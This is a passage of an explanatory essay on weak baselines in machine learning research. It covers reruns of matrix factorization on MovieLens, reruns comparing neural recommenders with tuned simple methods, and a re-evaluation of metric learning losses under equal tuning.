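The Bayesian version needed very little tuning. Longer vectors and more sampling steps both lowered the error, so the experiments went up to 512 dimensions and 512 steps, and kept libFM's default starting values. Gradient descent was tuned on a validation set taken from the training ratings, using all eight combinations of four values of λ and two learning rates.

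The extensions in the table date mostly from 2008 and 2009. Knowing which films a person chose to rate improves predictions even when the model ignores the star ratings themselves, and the day of each rating helps because tastes and habits change. Together, the extensions bring the error 0.015 below MRMA's, nearly as large a difference as the 0.018 between LLORMA and MRMA.

Plain Bayesian factorization ties with MRMA, because a difference of 0.0001 is negligible. The models with a clear lead use extra information, such as dates, that a method working from the ratings alone does not have. They were also given the list of films each user had rated in the hidden tenth, though not the ratings themselves. Netflix contestants had been allowed the same information, and Rendle and his co-authors say that removing it increased the errors only slightly. The tie is therefore the fairer measure of the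 newer methods. It still reflects badly on them, because papers had presented Bayesian factorization as one of the weakest methods on the collection.

### Warning signs in the published scores

A careful reader could have doubted the old scores without running any experiments. RSVD and Biased MF were reported at 0.8256 and 0.803, although they are essentially the same model trained in the same way. A third paper trained that model by alternating least squares and reported 0.7830. Bayesian factorization also uses this model and had been the best way to fit it on the Netflix data, yet it scored 0.8197 on MovieLens 10M. The published errors for this one model therefore differed by as much as 0.043, more than twice the gain from LLORMA to MRMA.

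Some of the conflicting numbers appeared in the same table. In *Hybrid Recommender System based on Autoencoders*, Strub, Mary and Gaudel (2016) compared their neural network with several older methods and listed Bayesian factorization at 0.8213 and alternating least squares at 0.7830. They used vectors of 10 numbers for Bayesian factorization and 200 for alternating least squares, and wrote that longer vectors did not significantly help Bayesian factorization. The table also shows alternating least squares, a method from 2008, level with the neural network AutoRec (0.7831) and ahead of LLORMA.

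The lower figure of 0.8197 comes from *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Stability* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which used vectors of 300 numbers, so short vectors cannot be the whole explanation for the poor scores. Two teams had independently obtained almost the same score, and each result might have seemed to confirm the other. Rendle and his co-authors do not identify what went wrong in either case.

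Li and his co-authors took the baselines' settings from the papers that introduced them instead of tuning them on MovieLens. With those settings, ordinary factorization got slightly worse once its vectors had more than 50 numbers. They attributed this to overfitting and presented it as evidence that their own method was more stable. In the rerun, ordinary factorization kept improving as its vectors grew to 512 numbers, and Koren and colleagues had shown the same trend on the Netflix data in 2009. The poor settings had exaggerated the new method's gain and led to a mistaken explanation of why it worked.

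The newer methods also had higher errors when other people ran them. LLORMA's inventors reported 0.7815, but Li and co-authors got 0.7855 with it, and Strub and co-authors got 0.7949. A method tends to score best when the people running it know it well and want it to do well.

### The Netflix Prize

Competitors for the Netflix Prize had already spent years tuning matrix factorization in public. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million ratings and offered $1 million to the first team to beat the error of its own system, Cinematch, by 10%. Cinematch had an error of 0.9514, and the winning entry reached 0.8554 in 2009.

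Contestants had the ratings for one held-out set, the probe set, and could use it for validation. Netflix withheld the ratings for the quiz set, which it used for the public leaderboard, and for the test set, which decided the winner. Quiz errors are typically about 0.007 lower than probe errors, because a team can add the probe ratings to its training data before predicting the quiz set. For example, the team Pragmatic Theory reported errors of 0.9156 on the probe set and 0.9088 on the quiz set for the same kind of model.

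Early attempts at factorization filled in the missing ratings first and had a probe error of about 0.94. Then a contestant, Simon Funk, trained only on the known ratings and reached 0.93. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, Funk's program was short and simple, and it beat Netflix's own system. Other teams took up the idea and, at a 2007 workshop, reported probe errors of 0.9227 and 0.9190 and a quiz error of 0.9094. The best published quiz errors for plain factorization eventually reached 0.8998 with gradient descent and 0.8985 with alternating least squares.

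The drop from 0.94 to 0.90 mixes probe and quiz results. Subtracting 0.007 from the probe figures gives Funk an error of about 0.923 on the quiz set, so later work on the same basic model lowered the error by roughly 0.025. The leading team's error fell by only 0.01 between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Experience with the model also spread unevenly among teams. Pragmatic Theory was part of the winning alliance in 2009, but the error of its plain factorization was still 0.01 higher than that of the best one, which had appeared the year before.

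The contest's rules explain why so many people worked on an old model. Netflix paid for a low error, whatever the method, and gave $50,000 to the leader in each year without an overall winner. The top entries combined over a hundred sets of predictions, most of them from factorization models, so a better factorization model directly helped a team's entry. Prize winners also had to publish a description of their methods, so rivals could learn from them.

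Researchers publishing on MovieLens had no such reason to improve a baseline. Rendle and colleagues point out that a good result from an old method is seldom considered publishable. Both datasets were public and had a fixed measure of error, but only the contest rewarded people for improving existing methods.

### Significance, shared code and hyperparameter search

Rendle and his co-authors also argue that three common signs of a reliable experiment do not show that the baselines were set up well. They consider all three necessary but not sufficient.

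A significance test measures only the variation within one setup. The poor score for Bayesian factorization had a standard deviation of 0.0004, so its gap to the newer methods was highly significant. But the rerun lowered the error by 0.056, about 140 times that standard deviation.

Reproducibility does not fix a baseline that was run with poor settings. MovieLens 10M is public, the procedure is simple and several implementations of the baselines are available. Li and his co-authors also released their code in 2016. ICML accepted their paper, and one of its reviewers, who had installed the code and read parts of it, called the comparison "coherent with the literature" and "very exhaustive". The comparison did agree with the literature, but the matrix factorization scores published there were poor too.

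A hyperparameter search can miss good settings. *AutoRec* (Sedhain, Menon and colleagues, 2015) tuned its baselines over six values of λ and nine vector lengths. These 54 combinations gave matrix factorization an error of 0.803. The 2019 rerun used just eight combinations to choose settings that gave 0.7756 with vectors of only 64 numbers. The earlier search tried no λ between 0.01 and 0.1, and the rerun found 0.04 best. The two programs may scale λ differently, so this gap is only a possible cause. But the later team knew which ranges were likely to work, because it took them from settings that had worked on the Netflix data.

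Some choices are never part of a hyperparameter search, such as whether to shuffle the training data, subtract the average first or stop early. An expert makes them without thinking and may not report them. For example, the ICML reviewer found that the code from 2016 clipped predictions to the range of one to five stars. This lowers the error, and the reviewer thought the paper should have mentioned it.

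The MovieLens results strongly support the argument that statistical significance and shared code are not enough to make a comparison reliable, since one clear counterexample shows this. They are weaker evidence that hyperparameter search is not enough. Rendle and his co-authors say the earlier papers searched reasonably, but the 0.8256 and 0.8197 came from settings copied from older papers, and Strub's team followed published recommendations for Bayesian factorization. Only the 0.803 came from a systematic search, and that search was coarse. A finer search on MovieLens itself might have removed much of the problem.

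### What the rerun leaves open

The rerun gave expert attention only to the old methods. Rendle and his co-authors concede that more careful tuning might also improve the newer methods, and say this would only be further evidence that experiments are hard to run well. That is a fair defence of their main point, but the possibility weakens their claim that all the recent methods do substantially worse than well-known baselines. They showed that the new methods' published scores do not beat those of old methods tuned by experts. How the two would compare if tuned with equal care is unknown.

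They also did not test whether the gains are additive, so a mixture of factorizations might still help a model that already uses dates and the list of rated films. They mention such mixtures, along with LLORMA's local factorizations and AutoRec's neural approach, as useful techniques from these years.

MovieLens 10M is also only one dataset, although a later study re-tuned iALS, an old factorization method for choosing which items to recommend, and found that its reported scores had also been too low.

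### Whether communities can tune baselines for most problems

Rendle and his co-authors propose that researchers stop running many baselines from scratch, because a small team cannot run them all well. Researchers would instead use standard benchmarks, with fixed data splits and measures, on which many people have improved each method's score over time. Competitions could motivate people to make these improvements, as on Kaggle, whose leaderboards work much like Netflix's.

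The methods developed over years of work on the Netflix data do not seem to be overfitted to it, which is the usual concern when researchers work on one dataset for so long. Teams ranked in nearly the same order on Netflix's public and hidden leaderboards, and the techniques that had worked best on the Netflix data also worked best on MovieLens a decade later. Both datasets consist of film ratings, however, so they are little evidence of how well the lessons carry over to other kinds of data.

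The effort of tuning baselines is a more serious obstacle. Plain factorization reached its best scores on the Netflix data in a contest with a million-dollar prize, for which tens of thousands of teams downloaded the ratings. Most research questions will never attract that much effort. Rendle and his co-authors acknowledge that most work on recommender systems does not use a standard benchmark, and that its tasks vary widely, from serving new users to explaining recommendations. New tasks have no tuned baselines, and new methods often seem most promising on them.

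A fixed benchmark is not enough either, since MovieLens 10M was fixed throughout the five years in question. It offered no reward for better baselines. The reward need not be a million-dollar prize. A journal or conference could publish improved scores for old methods, and reviewers could ask why one model has four different scores in the literature. For a problem too new or too small for either, the easiest safeguard is probably to involve someone who has used the baseline before. The rerun needed only eight configurations for gradient descent because its authors had years of experience with the method.

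## Top-n recommendation: neural models against simple methods

After the Netflix Prize, most recommender research moved from predicting ratings to top-n recommendation, in which a system gives each user a short ranked list of items, such as ten films. Neural models came to dominate this work. When other researchers reran the comparisons used to support these models, nearly all of the models lost to older methods on at least some datasets. The reruns also understated how well one of the older methods could perform, since it later scored much higher.

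### Ranking items and the simple methods

The data for this task usually record what each user watched, bought or played, without star ratings. Researchers hide some of these interactions, rank items for each user and check how high the hidden ones rank. One common test hides each user's latest item and ranks it among 100 random items that the user has not interacted with. The hit rate, HR@10, is the share of users whose hidden item reaches the top ten. NDCG@10 also depends on the item's position in the top ten. A hidden item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so rank 1 scores 1, rank 3 scores 0.5 and any rank below 10 scores 0. When researchers hide several items per user, they often report recall@20, the share of those items that reaches the top 20.

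The simplest competitor gives everyone the same list of the most popular items. Nearest-neighbour methods, which go back to the 1990s, tailor the list to the user. One of them, ItemKNN, recommends items that resemble those the user already has, and it treats two items as similar if the same people chose both:

similarity(i, j) = (users of both) / (√(users of i) × √(users of j) + h).

Suppose 100 people watched one film, 400 watched another and 50 watched both. With h = 0, the similarity is 50/200 = 0.25. Two films whose only viewer is the same person get a similarity of 1, the highest possible. With h = 100, the first pair gets 0.17 and the second 0.01. The setting h can therefore matter a great deal, yet the papers that introduced two well-known neural models, NCF and CMN, left it out when they used ItemKNN as a baseline. A related method, RP3β, follows random walks from the user to an item,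 then to another user who chose it, then to that user's other items. It also marks down popular items.

Linear models learn the similarities instead of counting them. SLIM (2011) and EASE (2019) score an item by adding up learned weights for everything in the user's history. EASE chooses the table of weights B that minimizes

|X − XB|² + λ|B|², with zeros on the diagonal of B,

where X has a row for each user, a column for each item and a 1 for each interaction. The zeros stop an item from predicting itself. A single formula gives the exact solution, and λ is the only setting to tune.

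### Twelve neural models rerun

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) reported in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* that simple methods could often beat six of the seven neural models they had managed to run. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) extended the study to six conferences in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*. To avoid choosing only papers that were easy to beat, they searched the proceedings from 2015 to 2018 and kept all 26 papers that proposed a neural method for top-n recommendation from users' past choices. To qualify, a paper also needed working code from its authors and at least one public dataset that other people could split in the same way. If the code was missing, the researchers emailed the paper's authors and waited 30 days. Twelve papers qualified, and the researchers got no reply for ten of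 the other 14.

They repeated each paper's experiment on its own data, with its own measures, and added baselines from a list of 13. They tried 50 configurations of each baseline on each dataset. The first 15 were random. A Bayesian search then chose the other 35, using the scores so far to decide what to try next. The whole project fitted 41,000 models and took 253 days of machine time.

Simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours beat the neural model in eight of the twelve cases. With linear models and matrix factorization added to the comparison, only one neural model was still clearly better than the baselines, and only on one dataset. The results for NeuMF, the best version of NCF, are typical of the neural models that lost.

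| HR@10 | MovieLens 1M | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.453 | 0.274 |
| ItemKNN | 0.663 | 0.877 |
| RP3β | 0.676 | 0.880 |
| SLIM | 0.716 | 0.868 |
| EASE | 0.719 | 0.868 |
| iALS (matrix factorization) | 0.711 | 0.876 |
| NeuMF | 0.709 | 0.878 |

NeuMF is close to the best method on both datasets, but a different method beats it on each. The count of eleven in twelve therefore supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. To pass, a neural model had to beat the best of up to 13 baselines on every dataset, which no single baseline did either. Three of the models lost on three of their four datasets and won clearly on the fourth. DMF, one of the three, had a hit rate of 0.782 on a sparse set of Amazon film ratings, compared with 0.735 for the best baseline. Still, the original papers had claimed to beat the state of the art, and most had not. DMF also took almost five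 days to train on MovieLens 1M, where iALS beat it after four minutes of training.

Weak baselines and tuning on the test data had helped the models look good in their own papers. Some papers used default or copied settings for the baselines, and one fixed the length of every baseline's vectors at 64. Many left out the simple methods altogether. CMN, for example, had beaten every baseline in its paper on data from Epinions, a consumer review site. In the rerun, its hit rate there was 0.495, while recommending the most popular items, which the paper had not tried, scored 0.664. In at least seven of the twelve cases, the neural model's code set the length of training using the test data or reported the best test score seen during training.

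Weak baselines then spread as NCF became the standard model to beat, and later papers could report progress by beating it. Two earlier models, CDL and CVAE, recommended scientific articles. On one dataset, CVAE raised recall in the top 50 from CDL's 0.058 to 0.081, but a simple nearest-neighbour method that matched articles by their content reached 0.199.

The one clear success was Mult-VAE, a neural network that compresses a user's history and reconstructs it. On MovieLens 20M it beat every baseline that predated it, with an NDCG@100 of 0.416 compared with 0.402 for SLIM. EASE, published a year later, matched it, scoring higher on three of the six measures.

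### The settings that stayed as published

Ferrari Dacrema and his co-authors tuned each baseline with 50 new trials. For eleven of the twelve neural models, they kept the published hyperparameters and chose only the length of training again. They retuned the twelfth, SpectralCF, because the test set its authors had shared did not look like a random sample. The baselines therefore got more new tuning than most of the neural models, which reverses the usual imbalance.

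Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues defend reusing the original settings because they used the same data and procedures as the original papers, whose authors had reported those settings as the best. They say they wanted to test the best reported results, and they accept that better settings may exist. After the 2019 study, NCF's authors sent them new settings from different search ranges, which raised the scores slightly but did not change the conclusion.

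This seems a good defence for checking published claims, because the original teams had every reason to tune their own models well and had claimed better results with exactly these settings. It is weaker for the broader claim that neural methods had brought little progress, which depends on how the models would perform if both sides were tuned with equal effort. The published settings may also have suited the original training length, which the rerun changed. In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues planned to retune the neural models in future work, but two years later they had done so only for SpectralCF.

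*Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2022), which Jannach co-wrote, removed the imbalance for two of the models, NeuMF and Mult-VAE, by tuning traditional and neural methods under identical conditions on three datasets. Neither model came first on any measure of accuracy. The largest dataset had only about 570,000 interactions after filtering, and Anelli and co-authors warn that larger ones might give different results. But on the kind of data most papers use, poor settings do not seem to explain why other methods beat these two models.

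### Matrix factorization, tuned by hand

The baselines could still be improved. NCF's central idea was to replace the dot product in matrix factorization with a neural network that learns how to combine the user's vector and the item's. In 2020 Steffen Rendle, Walid Krichene and two colleagues tested this idea against a carefully tuned dot product. According to *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025), they concluded that the dot product is the better choice when properly tuned. Their matrix factorization had a hit rate of 0.729 on MovieLens 1M and 0.890 on Pinterest, compared with the 0.730 and 0.877 that the NCF paper reported for NeuMF.

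A year later Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, turned to iALS, a version of matrix factorization from 2008 for data without ratings. Like the factorization models for ratings, it scores a user and an item by the dot product of their vectors, ŷ. Training minimizes

Σ (ŷ − 1)² over observed pairs + α₀ Σ ŷ² over all pairs + λ × (size of the vectors).

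The first part pulls the scores of items a user chose towards 1, and the second pulls every score towards 0. Without the second part, a model could predict 1 for everything, but if α₀ is too large, it would predict 0 for everything. The best α₀ depends on how sparse the data are and has to be tuned together with λ.

Rendle and his co-authors chose four benchmarks on which other researchers had reported poor scores for iALS, then tuned iALS by hand on validation data.

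| Benchmark | iALS, earlier | iALS, by hand | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 20M, recall@20 | 0.360 and 0.363 | 0.395 | 0.414 (RecVAE, neural) |
| Million Song Data, recall@20 | 0.211 | 0.309 | 0.333 (EASE) |
| MovieLens 1M, HR@10 | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.730 (NeuMF) |
| Pinterest, HR@10 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.890 (tuned dot product) |

The earlier scores in the last two rows come from Ferrari Dacrema and his co-authors, and a second team had reproduced them. The scores on the other two benchmarks come from other papers. Ferrari Dacrema and his co-authors had exposed undertuned baselines, but their own iALS baseline was also undertuned, even after a search of 50 configurations on each dataset. This error favoured NeuMF. In the rerun, iALS and NeuMF were almost level on both datasets, whereas hand-tuned iALS beats the rerun NeuMF by about 0.02 on MovieLens 1M and 0.015 on Pinterest.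 Hand-tuned iALS only ties with NeuMF's published score on MovieLens 1M, but the NCF paper had used the test data to choose the length of training.

The earlier search missed better settings even though its fifty trials were reasonable by the field's standards. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022) recommends at least 40 for a Bayesian search. Rendle and colleagues think automated search over all six of iALS's hyperparameters is unlikely to work well. They advise fixing the settings that matter little, then searching α₀ and λ together on a coarse grid with vectors of 128 numbers. They watch the separate parts of the training loss for signs of trouble, and double the length of the vectors until the scores stop rising. This led them to 2,048 numbers per vector on MovieLens 20M and 8,192 on Million Song Data. Long vectors explain only part of the improvement, because on MovieLens 20M even 64 numbers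 per vector were enough to beat the earlier results.

Their experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of tuning by hand, because they also changed the original method by making the penalty grow with the number of interactions a user or item has. They did not run an automated search on this improved version, and they do not say how many configurations they tried. One of the four, Yehuda Koren, had helped to invent iALS. The result shows that 50 automatic trials do not guarantee a well-tuned baseline, but an automated search that started from the same knowledge might have done just as well.

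Other old baselines have improved in the same way. BPR, a 2009 method that learns to rank chosen items above the rest, usually gets mediocre scores in the literature. Benigni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a correct, systematically tuned implementation matched several of that year's leading models. Berling and Svahn (2025) describe an undocumented default in RecBole, a popular toolkit, that can end an automated tuning search early.

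A rerun can therefore show that a baseline was too low, but it can't show that the baseline's new score is the highest possible. This matters more when a new model narrowly beats a supposedly corrected baseline. If the new model has already lost, a better baseline would only widen the gap.

### Tuned models against untuned ones

Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, ran seven neural models on three datasets, first with arbitrary hyperparameter values from plausible ranges and then after a systematic search. The NDCG@10 scores below show how large the effect of tuning can be.

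| | MovieLens 1M | Amazon Digital Music | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned neural model | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Worst tuned neural model | 0.100 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Best untuned neural model | 0.071 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Most popular items | 0.162 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| EASE, tuned | 0.343 | 0.086 | 0.164 |

On every dataset, the lowest-scoring tuned model beat the highest-scoring untuned one. Researchers could therefore have presented any of the seven models as the new state of the art by tuning only that one. On MovieLens 1M, tuning raised Mult-VAE's score from 0.006 to 0.294.

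This is an extreme case, though. The most-popular list scored at least twice as high as every untuned model, so including it would have shown that something was badly wrong. Mistuned baselines in real papers are harder to spot. On MovieLens 1M, for example, the earlier iALS score was less than 3% below the hand-tuned one and looked plausible.

Readers usually cannot tell from a paper how well its authors tuned the baselines. Shehzad and Jannach read 21 papers from five leading conferences in 2022, and only two gave the search ranges and final settings for all models and datasets. Six gave no information about baseline tuning. None of the code repositories contained the baselines or the search. These gaps do not prove that the baselines were poorly tuned, and Shehzad and Jannach say that their own earlier papers have the same gaps.

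EASE would have come first on all three datasets. Even with an arbitrary λ, it would have ranked in the middle of the tuned neural models. A method with one setting is hard to mistune, which makes it a useful baseline for researchers with little time.

### Intent-aware and diffusion recommenders

By 2025 these problems were well known, and researchers checked whether two newer families of models still had them. The first is intent-aware recommenders, which try to infer what a user wants at the moment, such as a present for someone else. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, found 13 recent papers at leading conferences and journals and got the code of five (38%) to run, almost the same share as in the 2019 study. Each of the five models was less accurate than at least one traditional method.

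All five papers fixed the length of the vectors for at least some baselines, in one case at 64 "for a fair comparison". The iALS results show how much such a limit can hurt a baseline. In one of the datasets used for another model, KGIN, test interactions leaked into the training data for 17,290 of 23,566 users. On a fashion dataset, KGIN took about 33 hours to train, while ItemKNN took under three minutes and was more accurate.

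The neural models again ran with their authors' settings, which can make a model look worse than it is. With the settings in its authors' code, DGCF had a recall of 0.133 on check-ins from the social network Gowalla, well below the 0.179 in its paper. With settings that another team had found by systematic tuning, it reached 0.173. RP3β still beat it with 0.183, but most of the original gap between them had come from DGCF's poor settings. On Amazon books, KGIN had a recall of 0.143 in the rerun, while the best baseline had 0.166. KGIN's paper had reported 0.168, which would have narrowly beaten that baseline, but the result could not be reproduced.

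IDS4NR, one of the five models, aims to recommend less popular items as well as to be accurate. In the rerun on a small film dataset, its top-five lists covered 39% of the catalogue, compared with 18% for EASE, but its recall was considerably lower.

The second family borrows diffusion models from image generation, where a network learns to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. In recommendation, the network cleans up a noisy version of a user's history. Benigni and colleagues reran four such models from SIGIR 2023 and 2024, a leading search conference. For each model, at least one existing method did as well or better, and in several cases a simple neighbourhood method did. Some models' results varied by as much as 18% between runs, so one lucky run could be mistaken for an improvement.

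Benigni and his co-authors also doubt that diffusion suits the task. A diffusion model learns to generate many plausible histories, but the usual test rewards a single, nearly fixed list of the most likely items. The models they examined restricted the randomness in the process so heavily that little remained.

The study has apparently grown since then. *Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says the study covers nine algorithms and that only a minority of the original results were fully reproducible. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, by Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema, still reports that well-tuned simpler baselines consistently beat the published diffusion scores. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about diffusion and have built a shared test framework for 14 diffusion recommenders, partly because existing toolkits do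 not standardize settings such as the number of noise-removal steps.

### Neural models that beat tuned baselines

Some neural models beat tuned baselines. On MovieLens 20M, RecVAE and two other successors of Mult-VAE scored higher than hand-tuned iALS on all three measures that Rendle and colleagues compared. The neural models' scores came from their inventors, but the iALS scores also came from experts on that method. On Million Song Data, however, both iALS and EASE were well ahead of RecVAE.

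Graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between users and items, have also had some success. Benigni and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison, led by Vito Walter Anelli, in which at least some of these networks beat traditional methods on certain datasets and lost on others. UltraGCN, which is much simpler than its rivals, was often the best of them. Shehzad and colleagues cite related work by Anelli as evidence that complex models can outperform baselines even after extensive tuning, and they note that companies have used such models successfully for years.

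Recommender researchers have had a regular place to publish these checks since 2020, when their main conference, RecSys, opened a reproducibility track. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, count 51 papers in the track up to 2025, with the yearly number rising from two in 2020 to 22 in 2025. One of the first two was the 2020 study of NCF and the dot product, which had 365 citations by February 2026, about three times as many as any other paper in the track. Said and Bellogín also find that the track's papers rely on the same few datasets, measures and procedures as the rest of the field. Many of those datasets are small. The fashion dataset on which KGIN needed 33 hours has 1.7 million interactions, about a sixtieth of the size of the Netflix Prize data. The reruns are therefore good evidence about the comparisons that academic papers usually make, but they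 provide little evidence about how the same models would compare on the much larger data of a commercial platform.

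## Metric learning: losses from 2006 to 2019 under equal tuning

In the recommender papers, researchers had mostly left out strong baselines or tuned them too little. In metric learning, a branch of computer vision, many papers also copied their baseline scores from earlier papers, and some of those scores were lower than a network gets without metric learning.

Metric learning trains a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 or 512 numbers, so that similar images have embeddings close together. A shop can then find products like the one in a customer's photo by finding the nearest embeddings. The method also works for kinds of object absent from the training data, which makes it useful for recognising faces.

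Much of the research from 2016 to 2019 focused on new loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. Papers often reported more than twice the accuracy achieved with a loss from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) reran the old and new losses under equal conditions and found that most of the reported improvement disappeared.

### The contrastive and triplet losses

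The two classic losses both date from 2006. The contrastive loss takes a pair of images from the same class, such as the same species of bird, and a pair from different classes. If the distances between their embeddings are d_p and d_n, the loss is

[d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊,

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The two margins, m_pos and m_neg, set how close is close enough and how far is far enough. With margins of 0 and 0.5, a same-species pair at distance 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss. A different-species pair adds 0.1 at distance 0.4 and nothing at 0.7.

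These margins are the same for every class, although some species vary more in appearance than others. The triplet loss avoids this by comparing distances with each other. It takes an image called the anchor, a second image of the same class at distance d_ap and a third of another class at distance d_an:

[d_ap − d_an + m]₊.

With m = 0.1 and d_ap = 0.3, the loss is 0.05 when d_an is 0.35 and zero once d_an reaches 0.4. Most triplets soon have zero loss, and the network learns nothing more from them. Researchers therefore often add a miner, a rule for picking informative pairs or triplets.

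Many later losses weight the pairs differently. Others, such as ArcFace and CosFace from face recognition, are classification losses. They learn a reference vector for each training class and pull each image towards its own class's vector, so they need no pairs.

Nearly all the papers used the same three datasets. CUB200 has 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, Cars196 has 16,185 photos of 196 car models, and Stanford Online Products (SOP) has about 120,000 photos of 22,634 products. Researchers train on half the classes and test on the other half. The usual score is precision at 1 (also called recall at 1), the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

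### Differences in networks, embeddings and images

The new method often differed from the baseline in more than its loss. Researchers in this field start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and these networks differ a good deal before any metric learning begins. Musgrave and colleagues measured precision at 1 for three common ones.

| Before metric learning | GoogleNet | ResNet50 | BN-Inception |
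|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 41.1 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Cars (Cars196) | 33.9 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| Products (SOP) | 45.2 | 52.9 | 50.7 |

Switching from GoogleNet to BN-Inception adds 10 points on CUB200 and 13 on Cars196. The web supplement to *A Metric Learning Reality Check* lists seven papers from 2017 to 2019 that used a better network than their competitors without disclosing it. In one of them, a widely cited 2017 paper that introduced the margin loss, the new method ran on ResNet50 and the competing methods on GoogleNet.

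Longer embeddings also raise accuracy. A 2019 paper on the ranked list loss used embeddings of 512 or 1,536 numbers, while five of its six competitors used 64. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) cut the embedding to 64 numbers and removed some other extras, and the method's score on CUB200 fell from the published 57.4 to 51.4.

Other differences appeared only in the code. Four papers from 2019 described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code also varied the size and shape of the crop, which helps to prevent overfitting. The code for one of these papers also kept some of the network's internal scaling parameters fixed, which the paper did not mention. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on CUB200. Gains over earlier methods were often only a few points, so a detail like this could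 account for much of a gain.

### Choosing the model on the test set

The supplement lists more than twenty papers from these years, none of which used a validation set. Teams typically chose hyperparameters by test accuracy, measured test accuracy at regular intervals during training, and reported the highest value.

A team that tries 20 configurations and checks test accuracy 50 times during each run has 1,000 scores to choose from. Scores from the same run are closely related, so these amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tries, but the highest score is still partly luck. Every later team that selects on the same test images can gain a little more this way, so reported accuracy can rise over the years without the methods improving.

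Musgrave and colleagues corrected all the faults at once, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from test-set selection. But the copied baseline scores account for a larger part of the reported gains over the 2006 losses.

### The origin of a low score

Papers in 2019 still reported a precision of 26.4 for the contrastive loss on CUB200. GoogleNet scores 41.1 before any metric learning, so this figure implies that training the network on birds made it much worse at telling them apart. The embeddings may have differed in size, but that can hardly explain a gap of about 15 points. Cutting BN-Inception's embedding from 512 dimensions to 128 before metric learning lowered precision by only half a point.

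Musgrave and colleagues trace some of these low scores to an influential paper, *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (Song, Xiang and colleagues, 2015). Networks train on small groups of images called batches. For the contrastive loss, Song and colleagues divided each batch of N images into N/2 pairs, so their batches of 128 images gave only 64 of the 8,128 possible pairs. For the triplet loss, they took N/3 triplets, or 40 from a batch of 120.

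They also set the triplet margin to 1, whereas Musgrave and colleagues found the best values to be 0.096 on CUB200, 0.119 on Cars196 and 0.045 on SOP. The margins are not on quite the same scale, because Song's formula squares the distances, but the margin of 1 was used in all experiments and was not chosen by a search.

Song and colleagues were open about the small number of pairs. They argued that existing methods wasted most of each batch, and their own "lifted structure" loss used all the pairs in it. But the contrastive loss can use all the pairs too. Only the new loss was given the extra pairs, so at least part of the gain credited to its formula came from using more of the batch. A blog post written in reply to Musgrave and colleagues, *In deep metric learning, The improvements over time have been marginal?* (2020), counts forming pairs and triplets inside the batch among the field's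 real breakthroughs. That seems right, and it is a reason to let the old losses use the technique too.

Later papers copied the scores instead of rerunning the losses. The supplement collects contrastive scores from eleven papers. Song's paper and four others give 26.4 on CUB200. Three more have identical scores on all three datasets, including 27.2 on CUB200. The scores in these eight papers therefore probably came from only two sets of experiments. One 2019 paper did report much better baselines, with the contrastive loss at 55.0 on CUB200 and 72.2 on Cars196, compared with Song's 21.7 on Cars196.

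With baselines this low, many papers could report relative improvements of over 100% on the contrastive loss and nearly 50% on the triplet loss.

### Fourteen methods with equal tuning

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus one of them combined with a miner. Every method used BN-Inception, the same cropping, 128-dimensional embeddings and batches of 32 images. They tuned each method's own settings, such as margins, with 50 rounds of Bayesian search on each dataset.

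To score a configuration, they divided the training classes into four groups, trained on three and validated on the fourth, and repeated this until each group had been used for validation. The validation images therefore showed species or car models that were absent from training, as the test images did. The search alone required training 8,400 models. They then ran the best configuration of each method ten times and tested it on the other half of the classes. The scores below are for the four models' embeddings joined into a single embedding of 512 numbers.

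| Precision at 1 | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
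| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |

The contrastive loss has the highest score of the fourteen methods on CUB200, but it leads ArcFace by only 0.6 points. ArcFace leads the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on Cars196 and by 3.1 on SOP. The 95% confidence intervals are mostly within half a point either way, so ArcFace's two leads are not due to random variation between seeds.

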